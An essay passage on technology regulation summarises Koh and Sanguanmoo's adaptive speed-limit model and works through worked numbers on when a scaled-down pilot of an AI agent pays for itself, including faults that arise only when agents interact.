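In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back. Both time and scale may reveal whether the technology is good or harmful, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also has more to gain from the technology than society does, or less to lose.

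The regulator could respond with taxes, a permanent cap or many other rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows privately and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The regulator uses new evidence to decide how much to raise the cap.

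The proof is long, but its central idea is simple. If the firm goes right up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm goes more slowly, it probably knows something worrying. Suppose society gains 10 from a good technology and loses 10 from a harmful one, while the firm gains 15 or loses 5. Society should expand the technology if the chance of harm is below 50%, but the firm will want to expand it at anything below 75%. If the firm holds back anyway, it must think the chance of harm is above 75%, and society is better off if it does hold back. (This ignores the value of waiting for news, which the full proof includes.)

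A second result concerns regulators who may later want to change a rule that looks good today. Firms that expect such a change will adjust their behaviour. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among rules with the same guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show how to include a benefit of delay other than learning. People can use the time to make the technology safer, which may be easier while it is still small. Anthropic gave this reason for delaying its next model.

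For AI agents, the weakest assumption is that the firm is always more eager than society to adopt the technology. A hospital that fears lawsuits might adopt a good diagnostic agent too slowly, and a speed limit would not correct that. The regulator also has to know how far the technology has spread, which is easy to measure by counting customers but much harder when a company uses a model internally. The regulator also needs a starting estimate of the chance of harm, as in Kaivanto's model.

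### When a pilot pays for itself

Supporters and critics of precaution often both favour pilots. ITIF wants governments to encourage them, and the OECD recommends small experiments and regular reviews instead of simply banning or allowing a technology. A pilot lets people learn from use while limiting the damage, but it also limits the benefits, so it isn't always worth running.

Suppose a fully released agent earns 10 a month for 12 months, and a fault would cost 1,000. The developer could first run a two-month pilot at one-tenth scale, which would earn 2 instead of 20 and so give up 18. If the pilot exposes a fault, the damage is 100 instead of 1,000, but the developer cancels the release and loses the 100 it would have earned in the other ten months. After subtracting that 100 and the 18 given up during the pilot, the developer saves 782.

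| | Full release | Pilot first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 120 | 102 | −18 |
| Fault, and the pilot exposes it | −880 | −98 | +782 |
| Fault, and the pilot misses it | −880 | −898 | −18 |

Let p be the chance of a fault and d the chance that the pilot exposes a fault if there is one. The pilot costs 18 in every case and saves 800 with probability p × d, so it beats full release if:

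p × d > 18/800 = 2.25%

The pilot has to catch at least 45% of faults to break even if the chance of a fault is 5%, and at least 75% if the chance is 3%. The critics of precaution are right about agents with less than a 2.25% chance of a fault, because even a perfect pilot would cost more than it saves.

Caution can also allow more innovation than a simple choice between full release and no release, because a good pilot can make a release possible. Full release is worthwhile only if p is below 12%, because above that the expected damage exceeds the 120 that the release earns. At 20%, full release would lose 80 on average, so a developer without a pilot should hold the agent back. With a pilot that catches 90% of faults, the developer can expect to gain 46.

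All of this depends on d. If the fault appears only at full scale, d is zero and the pilot loses 18 whatever the chance of a fault. The pilot may also do further damage by falsely reassuring people, since it would give a clean result whether or not the agent had the fault. The developer would still have to decide as before, releasing the agent if p is below 12% and holding it back otherwise.

The OECD unintentionally provides a good example in a thought experiment about a regulator who has modern scientific knowledge and must decide whether to allow the first steam engines. It suggests that the regulator could run small pilots. These might have revealed that boilers could explode, but no small pilot would have shown that steam power could change the climate, which the regulator knows only from modern science.

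Faults in groups of agents can be hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a fault would appear ten times a month at full scale. If single agents cause it, it should appear about twice in a two-month pilot at one-tenth scale, with an 86% chance of appearing at least once. If it arises when two agents interact, one-tenth as many agents form only about one-hundredth as many pairs. The fault should then appear 0.2 times on average during the pilot, and the chance of it appearing at all falls to 18%. With d that low, this pilot is not the best choice at any value of p, because it beats full release only when p is above 12.4%, and at that level it is better not to release the agent at all.

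The design of the pilot can change that. Suppose the full release would give 100 agents to each of ten companies, and agents interact only within their own company. A pilot with ten agents at each company contains 450 pairs. A pilot with all 100 agents at one company contains 4,950, a tenth of the pairs in the full release. This brings the chance of exposing the fault back to 86%. The second pilot forgoes no more benefits than the first, but one company bears all the risk.

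Even this pilot would miss a fault that appears only with agents from several companies, or with more than 100 agents in one place. A developer who suspects such a fault can still reduce the damage it would do, for example by limiting how many agents may share a system. If that halved the damage to 500 without reducing the benefits, full release would be worthwhile up to a 24% chance of a fault instead of 12%.
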